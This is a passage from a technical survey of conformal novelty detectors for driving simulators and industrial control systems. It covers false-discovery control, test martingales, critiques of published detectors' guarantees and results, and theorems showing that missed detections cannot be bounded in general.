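$$\frac{(1-\pi)\varepsilon}{(1-\pi)\varepsilon + \pi d}.$$

The table shows what happens over a million frames with ε = 0.01 per frame and a detector that catches 90% of novel frames.

| Novel frames | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
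|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 99.9% |

The detector is the same in every row, so a benchmark in which a tenth of the images are novel can give a very misleading idea of what an operator will see on the road.

Someone who has to investigate each alarm may prefer to directly limit the share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts a batch of $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/N$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. The expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, called the false discovery rate, is then at most $\alpha$.

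Suppose an operator reviews ten recorded drives overnight, with a calibration set of 199 drives and α = 0.1. The five smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.005, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.09, and the rest are above 0.1. The fourth is below its limit of 0.04, but the fifth is above its limit of 0.05, so the procedure flags four drives. A plain cut-off at 0.1 would flag five. If all ten drives are normal, any flag is a false alarm, so the procedure has at most a 10% chance of flagging anything.

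The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all come from the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually high scores, every p-value in the batch goes up. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds on average over calibration sets despite this dependence, but the share of alarms that are false can be higher for a particular calibration set. They tested this on seven benchmark data sets in which a tenth of the test inputs were outliers. They set a 20% target and used a variant of the procedure that also estimates how many inputs are normal. On one data set, Digits, the share of false alarms averaged 20.2%, but it was 26.6% or more for a tenth of the calibration sets. Calibration-conditional p-values lowered that 26.6% to 17.3%, but the detector then caught only 9.6% of the outliers instead of 41.7%. On Shuttle, where the outliers were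 easy to spot, the correction barely reduced detection, and the detector still caught 98% of them.

A lone novel input is hard to flag in a large batch. If one drive among 1,000 is novel and α = 0.1, its p-value must be at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration drives. If 50 drives are equally strange, 199 calibration drives are enough. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to controlling a moving car. Hennhöfer and colleagues mention versions that flag inputs as they arrive, but these are more conservative because they can't use later p-values.

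### Adding up evidence as frames arrive

A detector in a car can also wait for several strange frames before it raises an alarm. The detector of Cai and Koutsoukos does this with the power martingale, a running score that Vovk and others introduced in 2003:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \kappa\, p_i^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

$M_t$ is usually read as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on small p-values. The betting exponent $\kappa$ sets how aggressive the bets are. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 125.

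If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the bets are fair, since $\int_0^1 \kappa p^{\kappa-1}\,dp = 1$. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is a martingale, and one built from conformal p-values is a conformal test martingale. Ville's inequality says that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 satisfies

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\varepsilon \text{ for some } t) \le \varepsilon.$$

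To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/\varepsilon$. Fair bets can't raise the expected wealth above 1, and the wealth never goes negative, so the probability of reaching $1/\varepsilon$ is at most ε. If the alarm sounds at a wealth of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however many frames arrive. The bound is fairly tight. For a similar martingale, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) estimates that a threshold of 18.7 would be enough for a 5% limit, whereas Ville's inequality requires 20.

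The gambler loses money while nothing unusual happens. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and 20 frames a second, one minute of normal driving typically shrinks the wealth to about $10^{-100}$. Reaching 100 would then take 147 frames with p-values of 0.01, or more than seven seconds, instead of three frames. Averaging over all exponents helps a great deal:

$$M_t^{\text{mix}} = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{t} \kappa\, p_i^{\kappa-1}\, d\kappa.$$

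The mixture is like splitting the initial stake among many gamblers with different exponents, and it is still fair because an average of fair games is fair. Gamblers with exponents near 1 bet very little, so they keep most of their money. After the same minute, the mixture typically holds about 0.04, and about 40 strange frames then raise it to 100.

Another remedy is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the ratios of the present wealth to each earlier value and raises an alarm when the sum reaches $c$. The expected number of normal inputs before a false alarm is at least $c$, so at 20 frames a second, $c$ = 7.2 million gives an average wait of at least 100 hours. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, because false alarms will eventually occur, but the procedure doesn't lose sensitivity over time.

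Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested both procedures on measurements of 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones, using a betting scheme that switches between favouring small and large p-values. With nearest-neighbour distance as the score, Ville's rule with a threshold of 100 raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raised it after a median of 27, even with $c$ set to a million. Ville's median rose to 720 with a much less suitable score, the size of the error made by one of their quality predictors.

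### Betting against a fixed calibration set

Ville's inequality applies only if each bet is fair given the earlier p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives this fairness from a theorem that conformal p-values are independent when the data are exchangeable. The theorem concerns the online method, which adds each new input to the reference set after ranking it. Cai and Koutsoukos rely on the same theorem, but their detector ranks every frame against one fixed calibration set, so its p-values are dependent.

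Bates and colleagues calculated that the p-values of any two normal inputs have a correlation of only $1/(n+2)$, but the effect grows when a detector pools many p-values. For Fisher's test, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, they found that a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per batch approaches an actual rate of 20.5% when a large batch contains three times as many inputs as the calibration set, and 50% when it contains many times more.

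The mixture martingale has the same weakness. An unlucky calibration set makes normal p-values slightly too small on every frame, so the martingale can keep growing indefinitely. With 999 calibration frames, the chance that it passes 100 within the first twenty minutes of normal, independent frames is roughly one in six, whereas Ville's inequality would limit that chance to 1% if it applied. Over an unlimited stream, the chance is close to one half. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the bound does not automatically cover a fixed split. For this reason, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes its own false-alarm limits as nominal, checked by experiment but not proven.

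Letting the reference set grow restores the guarantee, but after a change the novel inputs join the set and begin to look normal. This stopped the wealth from growing in some of the wine experiments. Shaer and colleagues instead kept the set fixed and added a penalty to the bets to cover the error in estimating the normal distribution, as *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains. Their guarantee is calibration-conditional, and the penalty slows detection.

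Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out the fair odds exactly. The $n$ calibration scores divide the line into $n+1$ gaps. If $N$ of the first $t-1$ inputs fell into a particular gap, the next one falls there with probability

$$\frac{1+N}{n+t}.$$

With 99 calibration scores, the first normal input has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them. If it does, the second input's chance of doing so rises to 2 in 101, because the first result suggests that the calibration set has unusually few high scores. Bets at these updated odds are fair, so Ville's bound holds again, on average over calibration sets. In simulations with settings taken from Shaer and colleagues' paper, one version of this method reached an 80% detection rate sooner than theirs in every setting. Kuang and Xia also prove that a calibration set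 of fixed size limits the detection power of any method that makes no assumption about the distribution, however long the method runs, because a small shift can look just like an unlucky calibration set.

None of these bounds is guaranteed to hold when successive frames depend on one another. Han and Qu (2026) observe in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* that people who deploy such monitors rarely check whether their data behave as if exchangeable.

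## Which conformal detectors have been built for cyber-physical systems, and how well did they work?

The rank argument holds for any score, so the published detectors differ mainly in how they measure strangeness and how they combine p-values before raising an alarm. A detector that uses a nearest-neighbour score must store the training images, which Cai and Koutsoukos considered infeasible in a real vehicle. They trained neural networks to produce the score instead, and most later detectors for vehicles and industrial plants do the same.

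### Two learned scores

The first of their two scores comes from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder turns a random draw from that distribution back into an image. After training on normal images, the pair should rebuild normal images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The score is therefore the squared difference between the input $x$ and the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$, summed over all pixels.

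The detector makes $N$ draws for each frame, with $N$ between 5 and 20, and so gets $N$ scores and $N$ p-values from a single frame. It pools them with the mixture martingale, started afresh at each frame, and passes the logarithm of the result to a cumulative-sum test, known as CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta).$$

An ordinary frame contributes less than $\delta$, so the sum falls towards zero. Several strange frames in a row push the sum up, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

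The second score comes from deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a network $\phi$ to map normal images close to a fixed centre $c$. The score is the squared distance $\|\phi(x)-c\|^2$. The network has no constant terms, because with them it could easily learn to map every image to $c$. SVDD gives only one score per frame, so the detector pools the p-values of the last $N$ frames, again with the mixture martingale, and raises an alarm when the logarithm of the result exceeds $\tau$.

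### Two hundred braking runs

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on their emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each run began with the car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h about 100 metres behind a stopped car. The simulator's rain setting ranges from 0 to 100 and affects only how the images look, not the road's grip. The 8,160 training images and 2,040 calibration images all used settings from 0 to 20.

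In the test runs, the rain level started between 0 and 10 and gradually increased. It stayed below 20 in 108 runs, which counted as normal, and exceeded 20 in the other 92. The error in the estimated distance averaged about half a metre in normal conditions. In one of the rainier runs, it grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the one in front.

| Detector and settings | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Misses in 92 novel runs | Average delay (frames) | Median time per frame |
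|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, N = 5, δ = 5, τ = 42 | 2 | 0 | 17.9 | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder, N = 5, δ = 5, τ = 49 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder, N = 20, δ = 18, τ = 240 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 | 75 ms |
| SVDD, N = 5, τ = 8 | 2 | 0 | 15.1 | 2 ms |
| SVDD, N = 20, τ = 16 | 1 | 0 | 12.0 | 2 ms |
| SVDD, N = 20, τ = 17 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 | 2 ms |

The delay counts from the frame in which the rain setting passed 20. SVDD looks like the better choice because it detected rain at least as quickly and needed far less computation. The autoencoder with 20 draws took 75 milliseconds per frame, but a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. It was also more easily disturbed. In one normal run, it couldn't reconstruct a speed-limit sign accurately, and its p-values stayed low until the car passed the sign.

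A delay of 13 frames is about two-thirds of a second, during which a car at the starting speed travels roughly 17 metres. The alarm may well come soon enough to avoid a collision, but the test doesn't show this because the simulation stopped as soon as the detector raised the alarm.

### How much do zero errors prove?

Neither alarm rule contains an ε, and Cai and Koutsoukos chose $\tau$ and $\delta$ by a simple search for settings with an average delay below 25 frames. The conformal bound therefore doesn't cover the false-alarm rates in the table, which are supported only by the count of runs.

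Zero false alarms in 108 runs gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 2.7% per run, because a detector with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of raising none. For the settings with two false alarms, the limit is 5.7%. Zero misses in 92 runs gives a limit of 3.2% on the miss rate. These limits apply to new runs of the same simulated scene and assume that the thresholds were fixed before the test. Cai and Koutsoukos don't mention using a separate set of runs to search for the thresholds. If they searched on the same 200 runs, the limits could be somewhat too low.

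The runs were also short. The one normal run the paper describes in detail lasted seven seconds, and if that is typical, the 108 normal runs add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. Having no false alarms in 13 minutes is compatible with a rate as high as 14 an hour.

In the table, SVDD with $N = 20$ and $\tau = 16$ raised one false alarm in the roughly 15,000 windows of the normal runs, which suggests that its p-values may not have been independent and uniform. If they were, and the logarithms are natural, the wealth in a window would have an expected value of 1, so it would exceed $e^{16}$, about nine million, with a probability of at most one in nine million. The chance of any false alarm across all the windows would then be less than 0.2%. The most likely cause of the false alarm is dependence between neighbouring frames, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values in a window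 aren't guaranteed to be independent. A p-value of zero from their uncorrected formula could also have caused it.

Cai and Koutsoukos's second test used a network that steers a simulated car directly from camera images, with an attacker who paints two black lines on the road to lure the car off course. They calibrated the detector on 127 of their 633 attack-free images. It raised an alarm in all 105 attack runs, including the 36 in which the car didn't crash. But they report no alarm counts for attack-free runs of this system, and a detector that raised an alarm in every run would have scored just as well. The attacks also weren't designed to fool the detector, a harder case that they leave to future work.

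### Guessing how a clip was altered

CODiT, a detector built by Kaur and colleagues, scores windows of 16 consecutive frames because some failures are not visible in any single frame. For example, a car skidding sideways passes through positions that would each look ordinary in a photograph.

The detector picks one of five transformations at random: play the clip at double speed, shuffle the frames, reverse them, reverse only the second half, or leave the clip alone. A network then predicts which one was used. Because the network learned this task on normal clips, it should predict less accurately on unfamiliar ones. The score is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the network assigned to the correct transformation. A single prediction is a noisy measure, so the detector runs the procedure repeatedly with fresh random transformations, 20 times in the main tests,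 which gives 20 p-values for each window.

Kaur and colleagues combined these with Fisher's method. If $n$ p-values are independent and uniform, then $-2\sum \ln p_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. With $t$ as the product of the p-values, the combined p-value is

$$t\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!},$$

and the detector raises an alarm if this is below ε.

CODiT was compared with three earlier detectors on CARLA drives. The first was Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder detector. The second, published by Shreyas Ramakrishna and colleagues in 2021, uses a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder trained to encode separate features of an image in separate numbers. Its score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution for an image is from a standard normal distribution. It also uses conformal p-values and a martingale.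 The third, by Yeli Feng and colleagues, uses optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and has no false-alarm guarantee.

The comparison used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 100%, and one that does no better than chance has 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it measures the quality of the score but is almost no use for judging the calibration.

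| Condition | Autoencoder | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0% | 41.0% | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| Snow | 53.2% | 97.5% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Night | 50.9% | 95.6% | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The β-VAE did slightly better than CODiT on snow but worse than chance on fog, which means it tended to score foggy windows as less unusual than clear ones.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many novel windows. With the threshold set so that 10% of normal windows raise an alarm, CODiT caught 98% of foggy windows, 95% of night windows and 86% of snowy ones. A car would need a much stricter threshold, which would catch fewer of these windows.

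CODiT also outperformed the optical-flow detector on real video of skidding cars and on clips from a camera stuck on one image. Its AUROC on the skidding videos was 91% with five p-values per window, and between 85% and 88% when Kaur and colleagues used only three transformations. They also tested the method on walking patterns, treating healthy people as normal and patients with neurodegenerative diseases as novel. The overall AUROC was 84% to 87%, compared with 76% for a simpler baseline, but with the shortest window the baseline was better at detecting patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis.

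Using more p-values improves detection but takes longer. Kaur and colleagues measured about three milliseconds per guess, so 20 guesses run one after another take about 60 milliseconds. At 20 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, so this is slightly too slow to check a window at every frame.

### Why did the autoencoder fail in the second test?

The autoencoder detected every rainy run in its designers' test, with few or no false alarms. In the CODiT comparison, the same kind of detector did barely better than chance. The first result can't be luck, because a useless score would have raised alarms equally often in normal and rainy runs.

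The two tests used different scenes. Every run in the braking test showed a car approaching a stopped car, so the autoencoder learned from 8,160 images of nearly the same view, and rain stood out against them. Kaur and colleagues used 33 clear-weather drives of varying lengths, 20 of them for training. They made the fog, snow and darkness by editing images of normal drives, whereas the simulator generated the rain in the braking test.

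Fog and darkness also reduce contrast. If an image and its reconstruction both lose half their contrast, the squared pixel error falls to a quarter, so a low-contrast image can get a low score however unfamiliar it is. The same effect might explain the β-VAE's trouble with fog, but not the autoencoder's failure on snow, which adds detail to an image.

The CUSUM setting is another possible cause, and it would explain more of the figures. In the comparison, the sum covered only the 16 frames of one window, while the original detector could add up evidence over the whole run. If $\delta$ was too high for the new data, the sum would be zero in most windows, whether normal or novel. Most pairs of normal and novel windows would then tie, and the AUROC would be close to 50%. When Kaur and colleagues set a threshold meant to allow alarms on 10% of normal windows, this detector flagged only 2.3% of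 foggy windows, 1.8% of night windows and no snowy ones. They also found that its false-alarm rate was always much lower than ε. A score that is nearly always zero would produce both results.

The artificial weather may also have favoured CODiT, whose score depends on how hard it is to guess the order of the frames. If the software drew new snowflakes at random in every frame, rather than moving them continuously as real snow falls, the clip would flicker and the order would be harder to guess.

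None of these explanations has been tested, and the comparison left out the SVDD detector, which had done better than the autoencoder in the braking runs. The braking results clearly don't carry over to other scenes without new tuning and testing, but the table is not enough to conclude that learned image scores don't work in bad weather.

### Twenty p-values from one window

The proof of CODiT's per-window false-alarm bound requires the 20 p-values to be independent. Kaur and colleagues argue that they are, because each uses its own random transformation and its own random choice of calibration windows.

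This makes the p-values independent only when conditioned on the input window. When a car is waiting at a red light, for example, the window's 16 frames are nearly identical, so the network can't distinguish reversed, shuffled and unaltered clips. If few calibration windows show a stationary car, most of the 20 p-values will be small for this same reason. Across normal windows, the p-values are therefore positively correlated, and Fisher's method counts the same evidence repeatedly.

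Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 20 p-values are always equal. At ε = 0.05, Fisher's method then raises an alarm when $-40\ln p$ exceeds 55.8, the upper 5% point of a chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom. This happens when $p$ is below 0.248, so about 25% of normal windows trigger a false alarm, five times the stated limit.

Real p-values will be less dependent than that, but even weak dependence raises the false-alarm rate. If the logarithms of the 20 p-values have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the rate is about 15%, according to a standard approximation that matches the mean and variance of Fisher's sum.

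The draws from the autoencoder have the same problem. Cai and Koutsoukos state that the $N$ reconstructions of a frame are exchangeable and that the p-values are therefore independent. But the reconstructions all come from one frame, so if it contains a road sign that is hard to reconstruct, they will all have large errors. This affected their detector less because they set its threshold by experiment.

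Kaur and colleagues measured CODiT's false-alarm rate and found no such excess. On the skidding data, the rate was well below ε at every setting when they used 14 calibration windows, one from each of 14 runs. With about 862 calibration windows, it matched ε on average over five random splits of the runs. It was also close to ε in a similar test on CARLA drives, with about 2,800 windows.

These results are encouraging, but the experiments used five p-values per window, whereas the weather comparison used 20, and the excess grows with the number of p-values. With five, a correlation of 0.1 raises the rate from 5% to only between 7% and 8%, which would be hard to notice in five trials with 13 or 14 test runs each. The larger calibration sets also contained every overlapping window from each run, so they didn't meet the proof's condition that calibration examples be independent. The experiments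 show that CODiT can be roughly calibrated in practice with five p-values, but they don't establish the bound or test the version with 20.

The rate was low with 14 calibration windows because no p-value could be smaller than 1/15, which usually made Fisher's sum lower than it would be under the chi-squared distribution.

That floor also shows a problem with combining the p-values. In the weather test, CODiT had 13 calibration runs, so each p-value was at least 1/14, too high to raise an alarm alone at ε = 0.05. Fisher's method turns 20 p-values of 1/14 into a combined value of about 8 in 100 million, but the 20 calibration sets all came from the same 13 runs. If a normal window looks odd for a reason that affects every transformation, its chance of ranking first all 20 times could be as high as 1 in 14, so combining more p-values from one window is no substitute for more calibration runs.

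### Repairs

The simplest fix is to combine the scores before ranking them. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) does this for single images. It applies several random transformations, such as rotations, to an image and adds up the network's errors. It does the same for every calibration image, then ranks the new total among the calibration totals to get one p-value. The ordinary rank argument therefore applies, and the false-alarm bound holds.

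Adding up scores still improves detection. With CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as normal data and pictures of house numbers as novel data, the AUROC rose from 92.9% with one transformation to 95.7% with five. On a harder pair of photograph collections, it rose from 72.6% to 78.0%. The tests covered images and sounds but no control system, though CODiT could add up its 20 losses in the same way. However, with only 13 calibration runs, the repaired detector would never raise an alarm at ε = 0.05.

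Another fix is to keep the 20 p-values and use twice their average, which is the same safe rule used for cross-conformal p-values. With 13 runs, this method also could never raise an alarm at the 5% level.

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) describes a correction to Fisher's test for dependent conformal p-values. The correction raises the alarm threshold by an amount that depends on the number of p-values and the size of the calibration set. It accounts for the dependence that arises when different inputs share one calibration set, but it wasn't designed for repeated p-values from one input, where the dependence can be much stronger and doesn't disappear as the calibration set grows.

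The longer journal version of CODiT, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), adds a way to judge a whole run. It computes a Fisher value for each sliding window and merges these values with an average or with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest value by the number of windows. When suitably scaled, these merging rules allow any dependence between windows, but each window's value must itself be a valid p-value. The abstract again describes the predictions within a window as independent and combined by Fisher's method, so the new step does not fix the original problem. Using one of the merging rules within each window as well would fix it, but would make the detector somewhat less sensitive.

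### Industrial plants and newer vehicle detectors

Conformal thresholds have since spread to industrial control systems, where a false alarm can shut down a plant. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on sequences of plant measurements and set its alarm threshold by conformal calibration. Because plant data drift, they also adjust the threshold over time. They report that the detector found both accidents and attacks in a public data set while limiting false alarms. They claim that adjusting the threshold improved results in experiments, but the formal guarantee applies to the basic conformal method.

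Attackers who get into a car's internal network can send false messages to its brakes or steering. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports that Massaad and colleagues took an existing detector for such messages, also based on reconstruction error, and reinterpreted its threshold as a conformal one. This gives the detector's alarm rate a statistical meaning without changing the detector itself. The 2026 paper, which monitors pedestrian sensors in cities, identifies exchangeability as the obstacle to doing the same there.

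It also warns about "point adjustment", a common way of scoring detectors on time series. A detector that flags a single moment in a long anomaly gets credit for the whole anomaly, which makes nearly random detectors look good. Cai and Koutsoukos also counted a run as detected after one alarm, but they applied the same rule to normal runs, so it would not have made a random detector look any better.

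Conformal methods can monitor the learned component's output as well as its input. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) presents a monitor for classifiers, such as a network that reads traffic signs. The monitor uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible labels for each input, and it raises an alarm if the set contains more than one label. An empty set may mean that the input is novel. The guarantee limits how often the set omits the correct label, but it doesn't limit how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

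Some recent vehicle detectors don't use conformal calibration. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies CUSUM to the errors of a network that predicts where other road users will go. Classical CUSUM requires the distribution of errors both before and after the change. Given both, the detector took 8.2 time steps on average to detect a change and had an AUROC of 95%. With only the pre-change distribution, the delay rose to 12.4 steps and the AUROC fell to 89.5%. The false-alarm rate remained stable, but this depends on a good model of normal errors.

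Most of the driving results come from simulators, and evidence from industry suggests that they may not hold on real equipment. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. He designed the disturbances as an attacker might and allowed each detector a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the classical statistical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances, and the neural ones caught at least 89% of the instances of two. On the real facility, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and disturbance, and the neural detectors did worst. The two processes also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the drop. Still, nearly all the conformal detectors described here rely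 on neural scores, and a conformal threshold would not have preserved the neural detectors' detection rates.

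## Why does the guarantee say nothing about missed detections?

The detection rates in the driving and industrial tests all came from counting alarms on particular kinds of rain, skid or attack. No theorem guarantees these rates the way the rank argument guarantees the false-alarm rate. A better proof would not change this, because no useful detector has a bound on missed detections that holds for every kind of novelty.

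### One threshold, two distributions

Let $P$ be the distribution of normal inputs, $Q$ the distribution of the novel inputs that the system will meet, and $\tau$ the alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate and the detection probability per input are

$$\alpha = \Pr_{X\sim P}\big(s(X)>\tau\big), \qquad \beta(Q) = \Pr_{X\sim Q}\big(s(X)>\tau\big),$$

and the miss rate is $1-\beta(Q)$. Conformal calibration controls $\alpha$, which depends only on $P$. The miss rate depends on $Q$, which nobody knows in advance.

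The false-alarm bound holds for every score, including one that ignores the input and returns a random number. With 999 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, a detector using this score misses 95% of novel inputs on average, so no theorem that applies to it can guarantee a lower miss rate.

Even with a sensible score, a detector can miss every input from a novel distribution. Take any score and threshold for which the detector accepts at least one ordinary photograph of a dry road. Let $Q$ be the distribution that returns that photograph every time. $Q$ differs from the distribution of normal driving, but the detector misses every input from it, so $\beta(Q) = 0$.

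The calibration set contains no novel inputs, so engineers can't use it to learn which $Q$ to expect. The same calibration images are equally likely whether the car later encounters fog, snow or a broken lens, so the threshold is the same in all three cases, though the miss rates may be very different. A million more normal images would give a precise estimate of $\alpha$ but leave $\beta(Q)$ as uncertain as before. Engineers can bound the miss rate for a particular failure by collecting examples of it, which ordinary conformal calibration doesn't use.

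### The same false-alarm rate with different miss rates

Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of novel inputs follow a Gaussian with the same standard deviation but mean $d$. With a large calibration set, the threshold for ε = 0.05 is about 1.645. The miss rate is then $\Phi(1.645-d)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. For ε = 0.001, the threshold rises to about 3.09.

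| Mean of novel scores, d | Miss rate at ε = 0.05 | Miss rate at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 1 | 74% | 98% |
| −1 | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |

An engineer who sees only normal data can't tell which row applies. In the last row, novel inputs get lower novelty scores than normal ones, as foggy windows did with the β-VAE in the CODiT comparison. The table also shows that a stricter alarm level causes more misses. Even when novel scores average four standard deviations above the normal mean, cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% per input raises the miss rate from about 1 in 100 to nearly 1 in 5.

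### Would a better score help?

A better score improves detection of some novelties, but not all. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, even for a designer who knows the distribution of normal inputs exactly. A score reduces an image made of thousands of numbers to a single number, so many different images share the same score. A novel distribution can change how often each of those images appears without changing the distribution of scores. The detection probability then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the detector does no better than guessing.

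Their example uses points scattered around the origin in a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud. The score is based on the probability density, so a point counts as strange if it is far from the origin. If every point slides around its circle to the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$, the cloud collapses into a line, which would be obvious on a plot. But every point is as far from the origin as before, so its score hasn't changed, and at ε = 0.05 the detector still flags 5% of the points. A score that measured closeness to the diagonal would catch this change but miss others.

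Real novelties are unlikely to be this contrived, so the theorem isn't a reason to avoid building detectors. It only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible novelty. Zhang and colleagues also considered easier cases. If normal and novel inputs never coincide, a score based on a perfect model of the normal density separates them perfectly. If they overlap, some inputs could have come from either distribution, and no detector can avoid all errors.

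A model can fit normal data almost perfectly and still fail to detect novel inputs. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 novel ones that never occur in normal operation. If a model wrongly spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the novel images, it rates each of them as slightly more likely than any normal image, so a density score ranks them as the least strange. The model's average log-likelihood on normal data falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. With just 100 novel images, misplacing 0.01% of the probability produces the same ranking and lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.0001, which an engineer testing on normal images would hardly notice. Zhang and colleagues think such errors explain a well-known failure, in which models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rate pictures of house numbers as more likely than photographs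 of the kind they were trained on.

### Would more training data help?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether a large enough training set could overcome these difficulties. They call novelty detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, whichever permitted distribution produced the data. Ordinary classifiers can meet this standard without any restriction on the distribution, but they train on examples of every class, whereas a novelty detector has to learn from normal examples alone.

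Novelty detection is not learnable if the permitted distributions include every possible pair of normal and novel distributions. Fang and colleagues proved that, even when the two distributions cannot overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera produces a finite number of images, but even a 32-by-32 colour image has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions, so this exception helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every scenario.

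Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that ruling out overlap between familiar and novel inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even when the algorithm may use any classifier and as many examples as each case requires. Any finite training set leaves gaps where novel inputs could lie.

They also identified assumptions that make detection learnable. One is that every novel input lies more than some known distance $r$ from every possible normal input. A detector that flags everything further than $r$ from its nearest training example then never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rare as the training set grows. This detector uses the nearest-neighbour score, but its threshold comes from the assumed distance instead of from calibration. If the conformal threshold for the same score is no larger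 than $r$, a detector that uses the conformal threshold has both a false-alarm bound and a miss rate of zero.

Normal data can't confirm $r$, because $r$ describes the novel inputs. Weather also tends to change gradually. In Cai and Koutsoukos's braking test, a rain setting just below 20 was normal and one just above 20 was novel, so there was no gap between normal and novel inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties like such a gap. If so, success on a benchmark is weak evidence that a detector will catch novelties that lack those properties.

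### Conformal blindness

A detector that pools p-values over thousands of inputs can pick up changes too small to show in any single input, but only if the p-values change. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a large change that does not affect the p-values at all.

In his example, a forecaster predicts $y$ from $x$. The two variables are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The score comes from the true conditional density of $y$ given $x$, which is the ideal choice for making the narrowest reliable predictions. This density depends only on the prediction error, $y - x/2$.

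When the means of $x$ and $y$ both move from 0 to 2, the average prediction error moves from 0 to 1. A conformal test martingale detects this change easily, growing past $10^{255}$ over the next 10,000 examples. When the means move to 20 and 10 instead, the change is much larger, but the average error is still $10 - 20/2 = 0$. The p-values remain independent and uniform, so no conformal test martingale built on this score can detect the change with any betting scheme, however long it runs.

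The missed detection does not harm the forecaster in this case, because the predictions are as accurate as before. It matters more to an engineer who uses the same score to check whether a system is still operating in the conditions its tests covered. A network trained on values of $x$ near 0 may not behave sensibly near 20, and in a car the true $y$ that would reveal its errors often arrives too late.

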